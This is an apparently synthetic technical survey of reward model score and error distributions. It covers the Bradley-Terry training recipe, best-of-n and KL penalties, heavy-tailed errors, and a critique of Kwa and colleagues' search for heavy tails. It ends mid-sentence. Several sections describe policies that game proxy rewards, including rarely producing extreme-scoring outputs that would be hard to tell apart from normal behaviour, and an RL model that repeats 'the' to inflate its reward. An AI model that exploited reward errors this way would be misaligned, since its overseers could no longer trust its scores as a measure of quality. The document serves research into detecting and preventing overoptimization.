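# Empirical distributions of reward model scores and errors in language model outputs

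## Reward scores, reward errors and what the theories assume about them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that estimates the response's quality. Most reward models are language models with a small change to their output. Developers use the scores to train chatbots to give high-scoring responses and to choose the best of several candidate responses. Some responses score higher than their quality warrants, and strong optimization for the score tends to find them. Past some point, this optimization can lower quality while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

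Whether overoptimization happens, and how soon, depends on the distributions of reward scores and their errors, especially on how often extreme values occur. Theories of overoptimization have to assume something about these distributions, usually that they are bell curves or close to it. A few studies have measured the distributions directly. Their results need careful interpretation because training only partly determines what a reward score means.

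### From pairwise preferences to scores

The usual training data are comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe, which rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

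P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice.

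The network that computes r is typically a language model with one extra layer. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. A final layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. The training loss is a scaled variant of the Bradley-Terry loss.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and equivalent functions imply identical preferences. Each prompt has its own zero point, and comparisons within prompts contain no direct evidence about where it lies, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the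 first response is better.

This causes problems when scores from different sources are compared. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combines several reward models into an ensemble and notes that the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant for the prompt. It therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls them toward zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a similar centring term because the scores of its ensemble members could otherwise drift apart in absolute value, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. Comparing responses to different prompts would also give the prompts a common zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons, but the standard method does not use them.

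"The distribution of reward scores" can refer to two distributions, which can differ greatly because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. The per-prompt distribution consists of the scores of many responses to one prompt. The pooled distribution combines the scores of responses to many prompts, so its shape reflects both the spread within prompts and the differences between their zero points. For example, suppose the scores on each of two prompts are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of −4 for one prompt and 4 for the other. The pooled distribution then has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 4.1, unlike the distribution for either prompt.

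### Proxy reward, gold reward and error

The proxy reward U is the score a developer optimizes. The gold reward V is what a study treats as true quality, and the error is X = U − V. Human judgement would be the natural choice for V, but estimating an error distribution takes a very large number of labels, and human labels are expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and held back 10% of these for validation. They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Because the gold model can score any response with negligible compute, both U and V are available for as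 many responses as researchers choose to sample.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They evaluated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, which is enough to see fairly far into the upper tail of a single prompt's score distribution.

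The design measures the gap between two reward models. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long or confident answers, the shared error cancels in the subtraction and does not appear in X. A correctness check, such as running a program against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, avoids this problem, but it reduces V to two values, 0 and 1, and covers only tasks with checkable answers.

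Subtracting V from U makes sense only if they have the same zero and unit, and training doesn't guarantee either. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also had to rescale the proxies, which were miscalibrated because their training labels always favoured the higher gold score, however close the comparison was. They did this using a validation set whose labels reflected the gold model's confidence. Aouad and colleagues measure gains from each prompt's average reward, in units of a reference standard deviation of gold reward.

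Conclusions about the distributions of scores and errors depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the proxy score is U = V + E, where V is true quality and E is noise independent of V. Doubling every proxy score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but the error becomes 2U − V = V + 2E, which rises with V. Nonlinear transformations have stronger effects. If U is normally distributed, exp(U) is lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, although the ranking is again unchanged. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an early mathematical treatment of the subject, includes the caveat that U and V may be the natural quantities and X = U − V an artificial construction.

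### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize for a reward score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The unmodified language model is called the base policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses. As n grows, the selected response tends to come from a smaller fraction at the top of the score distribution. With n = 64, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gold reward of the selected response depends on the scores only through their ranks within the prompt. Best-of-n is therefore unaffected by the arbitrary zero point or by any change of scale that preserves the order of responses.

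The other common method is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. It is 0 for identical policies and log 2, or about 0.69, for a policy that picks at random from the better half of the base policy's responses. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each response its base probability multiplied by exp(U/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The scale of U therefore matters, unlike in best-of-n.

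Researchers commonly give the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound and can be far too large. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 for any n. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever repeat one, which is more likely for long free-form answers than for short ones.

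### Describing the shape

Two summary statistics, skewness and excess kurtosis, recur in the measurements. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution, positive if the longer tail is on the right and negative if it is on the left. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes the value 0 for a normal distribution. A positive value means that more of the variance comes from rare large deviations than in a normal distribution.

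Neither number determines the shape of the top of the distribution. A few extremely low scores raise kurtosis as much as a few extremely high ones, but only the high ones matter for selection. Kurtosis can also be large for a variable that has no tail. For example, a variable that equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 95.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(cx) · P(X > x) grows without bound as x goes to infinity, for every positive c. This means the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, Student's t-distribution and the lognormal are all heavy-tailed. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal, the exponential and every bounded distribution.

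The usual graphical check is the Q-Q plot, which plots each sample value against the value a reference distribution would have at the same rank. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points form a straight line, even if their means and spreads differ. With a normal reference, points that curve above the line at the right-hand end show an upper tail heavier than normal, and points that curve below it show a lighter one. An exponential reference tests more directly for heavy tails in the technical sense. Some studies also use the Hill estimator, which estimates tail heaviness from the largest values in a sample.

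Strictly, no reward model can have heavy-tailed scores. A language model accepts inputs of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible responses and their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well over its actual range. The term then describes only the observed range, which is limited by the sample. A sample of ten thousand responses provides almost no information about scores above the top one in ten thousand.

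Gui and colleagues quantify this limitation. If two reward models behave identically except in the top fraction δ of their scores, their expected gold rewards under best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of V. At n = 100, a defect in the top hundred-thousandth of scores therefore changes expected gold reward by at most 0.1% of that range. In their simulations, which ran up to n = 512, gold reward rose and then fell in every setting where errors followed a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed and should eventually cause the same decline under the same theory, but gold reward was still rising at n = 512.

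### Three assumptions

The strongest assumption in the theoretical literature is that scores and errors are Gaussian, or normally distributed, which gives exact formulas. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward V and the error X are independent and normal, a response whose proxy reward is one point higher has an expected gold reward that is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) points higher. The rest of the expected increase is error. For jointly normal rewards, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that no selection rule can gain more than √(2 log N) standard deviations of true reward from N samples, which is 3.0 for a hundred samples and 4.3 for ten thousand. Aouad and colleagues also assume independent normal gold rewards to derive their scaling law.

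*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows normally distributed quality V and error X to be correlated. If their covariance is c and quality varies more than error does, the expected gold reward of outputs whose proxy reward U exceeds a high threshold t grows roughly as t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). Correlation therefore changes the slope, but the growth remains roughly linear. If U and V are jointly normal, expected gold reward can either rise or fall as proxy reward increases, but it cannot rise first and fall later.

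A weaker assumption, that errors are light-tailed, supports bounds and limits rather than exact curves. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the best-known example, proves that heavy-tailed error can let a policy reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality, and that light-tailed error does not if it is also independent of quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the stricter assumption that errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of some normal curve. On average, the score of the best of K candidates then overstates its quality by at most a bias term plus √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the errors. This bound holds however error and quality are related, but it limits only the overstatement and does not guarantee that quality rises.

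Such guarantees require additive independent error, meaning that the proxy is gold reward plus noise and the noise has the same distribution for good and bad responses. Gao and colleagues' formula, Kwa and colleagues' guarantees and Gui and colleagues' main theorem all use this assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls it a really strong assumption. A reader's comment under the essay objects that proxies tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs. A competent judge can rate ordinary research proposals accurately and still be fooled by one that contains superhuman manipulation, and independent noise is a poor description of that failure.

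If the error is not independent of the gold reward V, the guarantee of unlimited gain in V can fail even when every error is normal with mean zero. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle band, because a V of 10 is far rarer than an error large enough to produce a score of 10. The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected gold reward as the proxy score rises, but the limit is 1, the top of the band, because better responses within the band need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. With either value the expected gold reward stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error had the same variance at every V.

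Reward errors do more damage when they vary most among bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that if V is bounded and the error is normal with a spread that depends on V, expected gold reward under best-of-n approaches the quality level where the spread is largest as n grows. If that level is below average, heavy selection does worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence between quality and error can make lighter-tailed errors more harmful than heavier-tailed ones, reversing the usual ranking. In their example, quality follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mostly on poor responses. Expected quality falls to zero as selection gets stricter, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

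### One selection problem with three errors

Even when reward error is independent of quality, the quality of the selected responses can depend heavily on the error's tail, as the following example shows. Let quality V be standard normal, so that the average response has quality 0, and let the error X be independent of V. Suppose we keep only responses whose score U = V + X is above a threshold t. Raising t is a simplified version of raising n in best-of-n. The table gives the expected V of the responses we keep, calculated directly, when X is standard normal, exponential with rate 1, so that P(X > x) = exp(−x), or power-law with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1.

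| Error X | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 | As t grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.75 | 2.68 | 5.10 | grows roughly as t/2 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | levels off at 1 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.31 | returns to 0 |

The three errors have similar variances (1, 1 and 0.75). The power-law error has the smallest variance but the worst outcome, so variance alone does not predict how bad the outcome will be.

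The exponential case has a short derivation. A response of quality v, with v below t, passes if its error exceeds t − v, which has probability exp(−(t − v)) = exp(−t) · exp(v). The factor exp(−t) is the same for every response and cancels. Among the responses that pass, V therefore has a density proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(v) = exp(1/2) · exp(−(v − 1)²/2),

which is a normal curve centred at 1. Responses with v above t pass almost regardless of their error, but as t grows they become vanishingly rare compared with the rest. The threshold has dropped out of the formula, so a stricter one brings in larger errors and no better responses. The ceiling also comes early. At t = 3, where about 8% of responses still pass, expected V has reached 0.98.

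The same reasoning covers the other two rows. A response can exceed a high threshold t through high quality or large error, and the most likely combination is the one where an extra unit of either reduces the probability density by the same factor. For standard normal V, the log density falls at rate v, so each further unit of quality is rarer than the last. Normal error behaves the same way, so quality and error each contribute t/2. For exponential error, each extra unit reduces the density by a constant factor of e, so quality stops rising once v reaches 1. For power-law error, each extra unit reduces the density by a smaller factor as the error grows. The rate at which the log density falls shrinks roughly as 3/t, expected quality shrinks with it, and nearly all of the selection pressure goes into finding responses with large errors.

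Light-tailed error does not guarantee that quality keeps rising with stronger selection. Exponential error is light-tailed by the standard definition, but when its rate is 1, selection stops improving quality after a gain of one standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem on threshold selection by requiring that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) go to 0, where X is the error. For exponential error of rate 1, the ratio stays at 1/e, about 0.37. They state their companion guarantee for a KL penalty in terms of light tails only, but it needs the stricter condition too. Multiplying base probabilities by exp(U/β), where U is the reward score, moves the mean of quality V to 1/β. With exponential error of rate 1, however, the weights have a finite total only when β is greater than 1. Expected V under the optimal policy therefore stays below 1, and no optimal policy exists when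 β is 1 or less.

Gold rewards are often bounded in practice, and Gui and colleagues derive what happens in that case as the model samples more answers. If the error is normal, expected gold reward approaches the best possible value. If the error is heavy-tailed, it returns to the base policy's average. If the error has an exponential upper tail with rate λ, it levels off at E(V · exp(λV)) / E(exp(λV)), where V is the gold reward. This is the mean of V after weighting each response by exp(λV). For example, if V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right 20% of the time levels off at about 40% when λ = 1.

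In that binary setting, the three cases are in principle easy to tell apart by plotting, for the incorrect responses, the logarithm of the fraction that score above s against s. The curve bends downward ever more steeply if the error is normal, approaches a straight line if its tail is exponential, and flattens out if its tail is heavy. Gui and colleagues recommend this plot over the usual measures of ranking accuracy, which average over the whole distribution and so mostly reflect responses that best-of-n would never select.

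## Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso: a search for heavy tails (2024)

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty may give no protection against overoptimization if reward errors have heavy tails. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. However, one sample was ambiguous, and they measured scores, whereas their theorems concern errors.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence

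Developers penalize KL divergence because they expect a model that stays close to the base policy to avoid the reward model's worst mistakes. The first theorem shows how this can fail. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, target mean M and KL budget ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

To build one, choose a high threshold t and let p be the base probability of a score above it. Raise that probability to a, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The mean rises by at least about a·t, and the KL divergence is about a·log(a/p). Now set a = c/t, so that the gain is at least about c for every t. The cost is then at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), and its behaviour depends on the tail:

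- For an exponential tail of rate 1, log(1/p) equals t, so the cost stays near c wherever the threshold lies.
- For a normal tail, log(1/p) is about t²/2, so the cost grows with t.
- For a heavy tail, log(1/p) eventually falls below any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose P(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces them 1.6 times in 100,000 raises the mean by about 24 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A higher threshold can give a larger increase in the mean with a smaller KL divergence.

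The result applies to language models because they generate a response one token at a time and its score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of complete responses therefore corresponds to some policy that chooses tokens one by one.

A companion theorem shows that if quality V is light-tailed under the base policy, its mean can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. Together, the two theorems imply that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no gain in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither theorem requires error and quality to be independent.

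Such a policy matches the base policy almost all the time and very rarely produces a response with an enormous score. In an earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the same researchers wrote that it could be impossible to tell this policy from the base policy by its actions. They changed "impossible" to "difficult" after a reader objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses, which developers could easily catch as outliers.

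The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. Under a cap, a model that already cheats occasionally can make each cheat more extreme without increasing its KL divergence. It can also make room under the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall back towards the base policy's.

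If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, expected V under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, except when the error is exponential. Selecting responses above a score threshold gives similar results. Heavy-tailed error returns expected V to the base policy's average if V has a sufficiently lighter tail and the error meets a slightly stricter definition of heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

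Kwa and colleagues checked the theory on artificial errors. They drew V and the error X independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 in most cases, and applied best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal error, V kept rising as n increased. They also paired three heavy-tailed errors (lognormal, and Student's t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom) with two distributions of V. In five of the six combinations, V began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked around the largest n tested.

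In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on a proxy reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model first wrote reasonable text that used the word slightly too often. Later it repeated the word constantly, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but that clipping can do damage where true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

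### Three samples of scores

The measurements used two reward models. One came from the OpenAssistant project and was built on Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The other was Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters.

The paper is inconsistent about which models scored the random strings. In the methods section, Kwa and colleagues write that the Pythia model and "Llama 7B-chat" did, but in the results and captions they name Starling instead of Llama. Starling must be right, because Llama 7B-chat is a chatbot and doesn't output scores. According to the model card for *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, its developers made Starling from Llama2-7B-Chat by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, which may explain the mistake.

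| Reward model | Texts scored | Number | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random strings of 1,024 tokens | 30,000 | close to normal |
| Starling 7B | random strings of 1,024 tokens | 30,000 | slight right skew, tails heavier than normal |
| Starling 7B | text by Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens | 16,000 | left skew, otherwise close to normal |

Only the middle sample is ambiguous. Its normal Q-Q plot shows tails heavier than normal. An exponential Q-Q plot of the upper half of the scores has one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but the rest of the curve fits either hypothesis. For the Llama texts, the exponential plot bends downward, which indicates an upper tail lighter than exponential. The left skew also puts the longer tail on the low side, where a policy optimized for high scores can't exploit it.

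Kwa and colleagues rightly give more weight to the Llama texts, because their theorems concern scores under the base policy and nobody would use a random token generator as one. But each Llama text began with five random tokens rather than a user's prompt, and Starling's developers trained it to score responses to prompts. If the starting tokens differed between texts, the sample also pools scores with different zero points. It therefore doesn't show the spread of scores for one prompt or across realistic prompts.

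The sample size also limits the conclusion. A sample of 16,000 texts shows roughly what best-of-16,000 sampling would select, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 8.7 nats. A policy trained to a larger divergence can concentrate on responses that are probably missing from a sample of this size.

In an earlier post, the researchers gave only the maximum scores, which were below 100, and called this consistent with light tails. This is weak evidence because a maximum depends on the scale of the scores and the sample size. For example, the highest of 30,000 draws from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is typically about 13.

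### The Hill estimator on near-normal scores

Besides Q-Q plots, Kwa and colleagues relied on the Hill estimator. Sort the scores from the highest down, U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ …, and choose how many of the top scores to use, k. The estimate is

H = (1/k) · [log(U₁/Uₖ₊₁) + log(U₂/Uₖ₊₁) + … + log(Uₖ/Uₖ₊₁)].

If the tail follows a power law, P(U > x) = C/x^α, the logarithm of the ratio of a high score to the cut-off has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so H estimates 1/α. Because the right k is unknown, researchers plot H against k (a Hill plot) and look for a plateau.

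For Starling's scores on random strings, H appeared to settle at 0.20 for the higher scores and fluctuated for the lower ones. Kwa and colleagues describe this as consistent with a light tail, but taken literally, 0.20 indicates a power law with exponent 5. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has such a tail, and it was one of the error distributions that caused overoptimization in their simulations. Neither interpretation is reliable, as the values of H for some known distributions show. The table gives the values that a very large sample would produce, calculated directly.

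| Distribution of scores | Cut-off | Share above cut-off | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.75 | 4.0% | 0.20 |
| Standard normal | 2 | 2.3% | 0.16 |
| Standard normal | 3 | 0.13% | 0.09 |
| Standard normal, all scores lowered by 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.29 |
| Standard normal, all scores raised by 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of log scores 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.3% | 0.19 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.65 | 2.3% | 0.27 |

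A normal distribution gives an H of 0.20 with the cut-off at the top 4% of scores and 0.16 with it at the top 2.3%. A lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, gives 0.19 at the 2.3% cut-off. More data would not help much, because the difficulty is in interpreting H. For the normal distribution, its standard error is already below 0.01 when it is calculated from the top 2.3% of 30,000 scores.

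The estimator also depends on the zero point of the scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves H unchanged because the constant cancels in each ratio, but adding a constant changes every ratio. Lowering all the scores of a normal sample by one standard deviation raises H from 0.16 to 0.29, which is higher than the value for Student's t. H is undefined if the cut-off is zero or negative. Training on comparisons leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary, so the level of H has no fixed meaning for its scores.

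How H changes with the cut-off is more informative than its level. As the cut-off rises, H keeps falling for a normal distribution but levels off for a power law. The Hill plot for the Llama texts has no plateau, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that it contains no evidence of a heavy tail. However, the test can only detect power laws. H also drifts towards zero for a lognormal distribution, even though a lognormal error is heavy-tailed enough for catastrophic Goodhart. In the simulated examples in Entropic Thoughts' *Various Hill Plots*, the plots for normal, exponential, logistic and lognormal samples look much alike, and a clear plateau appears only for very heavy tails, such as Student's t with one degree of freedom.

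The exponential Q-Q plot is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the zero point and can reveal heavy tails that are not power laws. The case for light tails in the Llama texts therefore rests mainly on the downward bend of that plot. (*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts Hill's idea to scores confined between 0 and 1, where a heavy tail means something different.)

### A search for extreme scores

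Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored 2.2377, but its log probability under Llama 2-chat was −1339.70, so the chatbot would practically never write it.

They then asked what a policy would gain by producing this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaving like Llama 2-chat. With a = 0.01, the KL divergence is about

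0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 0.01 · 1335.1 = 13.35 nats.

The paper has a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the result negative, but the stated total of 13.35 is correct. The paper also gives the gain in mean reward as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that expression equals 0.0190. A minus sign is probably missing from the average score of Llama 2-chat's text, since a score of −0.3329 gives 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257. The conclusion is the same either way.

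This gains very little reward for the KL divergence, about one point per 520 nats. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top 1.6 in a million of the base policy's responses, which would raise the mean score by about 4.9 standard deviations if scores were exactly normal. A single string used 1% of the time would have to score 100 points above average to raise the mean by even one point.

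The search therefore found no string that would make catastrophic Goodhart worthwhile, but it did not measure the tail. The 13.35 nats figure applies to only one string, and other strings with the same score may be far more probable. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and that a stronger method might find higher scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy to exploit a newer, 8-billion-parameter reward model, leaving it free to produce nonsensical text. Under a KL penalty, its scores had an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's. Ratings from a second reward model, which the policy did not optimize, first rose and then fell. Because the heavy-tailed scores come from a trained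 policy, they don't contradict light tails under the base policy, but they suggest that a sample from the base policy can miss very high scores that the policy reaches after training.

### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

The measurements are of the proxy reward U, but the theorems are about the error X = U − V. Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed error. Whether this holds depends on how error and quality are related.

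If X and V are independent, the step is sound. Let m be the median of V. Whatever the error, at least half of responses have V ≥ m, and any of these with an error above x has a score above x + m. Hence

P(X > x) ≤ 2 · P(U > x + m).

Apart from a constant shift, the upper-tail probability of the errors is at most twice that of the scores, so if the scores have a light upper tail, the errors must too. In practice, the bound is useful only up to the highest scores in the sample.

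Without independence a weaker bound remains. An error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a quality below −x/2, so

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2).

Scores can therefore be light-tailed while errors have a heavy upper tail only if quality has a heavy lower tail, meaning that some disastrously bad responses still receive ordinary scores. Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote that U could be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. It seems more plausible for tasks where a bad answer can do much more harm than a good one can do good. For example, a reward model that misses a dangerous error in medical advice gives an ordinary score to a response with a very low V. In such cases, light-tailed scores would prevent proxy reward from growing without limit at a fixed KL divergence, but quality could still fall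 a long way at a small KL divergence, since the theorem about heavy tails applies equally to −V.

A heavy upper tail of quality is less dangerous. If a few responses are exceptionally good and the reward model rates them as merely good, the large errors are all negative. Selection then misses the best responses, but these errors don't make it favor bad ones.

Light-tailed errors can still make optimization harmful if they depend on quality. Suppose V is standard normal and X = −2V. Then U = −V, so selecting the highest scores selects the worst responses, although all three variables are normal. This problem can't be detected from the score distribution, because U would also be standard normal if the proxy were perfect and X were always zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this example from their result on jointly normal quality and error by requiring quality to vary more than error. Kwa and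 colleagues' own counterexample, in which the error's spread depends on V, shows that dependence can make optimization harmful even when light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality.

A weak correlation between scores and gold reward among top-scoring responses is also not by itself a sign of heavy tails or overoptimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when quality and error are jointly normal, their proxy's correlation with quality among responses above a threshold t falls towards zero roughly as 1/t, even when expected quality keeps growing.

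### Why overoptimization still occurs

Gao and colleagues had already found that gold reward falls under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues noted that this was puzzling, because quality should keep rising if error is light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the independence assumption fails, since a policy optimized for high error may produce features that raise the proxy reward but lower true quality. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that responses with large errors would be no worse than others.

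In a footnote they give two alternative explanations. Better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. None of the three samples can distinguish these explanations, since none includes a measurement of V.

There is also a simpler possibility. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and light-tailed, independent error can cause a decline long before the limit applies. Suppose V is standard normal and X is normal with standard deviation 1 for 99% of responses and 10 for the other 1%, independently of quality. This error is light-tailed and satisfies the conditions of the reassuring theorems. Yet the expected quality of a response with score u behaves as follows:

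| Score u | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected V | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Above a score of about 4, a rising share of responses come from the 1% with large errors, and expected quality falls sharply. Expected quality then rises again as roughly u/101, where u is the score, and would return to its peak only at a score near 190. That is 19 standard deviations above the mean even for the responses with large errors, so no realistic amount of optimization would reach it.

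A Q-Q plot of 16,000 scores would reveal this particular error, because about 0.2% of scores exceed 8. If only one response in 100,000 had the larger error, a sample of that size would most likely contain no such response, but the decline would still occur, at a higher score. A tail that is light in the technical sense is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the outcome of a given amount of optimization depends on the shape of the errors over the range of scores that the policy reaches.

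### Later evidence on score tails

Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. The scores of their own proxy, a reward model with half a billion parameters, looked close to normal in a histogram and a Q-Q plot. This agrees with the result for Llama's texts, and the sample is more relevant because it uses real prompts.

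Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had to create heavy tails to study them. They raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. When they trained a policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, its ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Replacing KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse.

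Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator and a search but did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether the estimate was stable across thresholds. The generalized Pareto distribution describes how far scores exceed a high threshold. For a score above the threshold, the probability of exceeding it by more than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and the tail index ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ, and a negative ξ means a tail with an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential.

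This method avoids the zero-point problem because it uses only distances from the threshold. Like the Hill estimator, though, it can miss some heavy tails. The light-tailed normal and heavy-tailed lognormal distributions both have ξ = 0 in the limit, so an estimate near zero does not prove that a tail is light.

Zhou also gives the standard error of such estimates of ξ, which is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n scores above the threshold. For the 16,000 Llama texts, the 95% margin of error for ξ near zero is about ±0.07 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and about ±0.15 at the 99th. A power law with exponent 5 has ξ = 0.2, so the sample was large enough to test for one at the 95th percentile, but barely large enough at the 99th.

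Zhou's own measurements use other kinds of score. Four open language models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. The analysis produced three false alarms:

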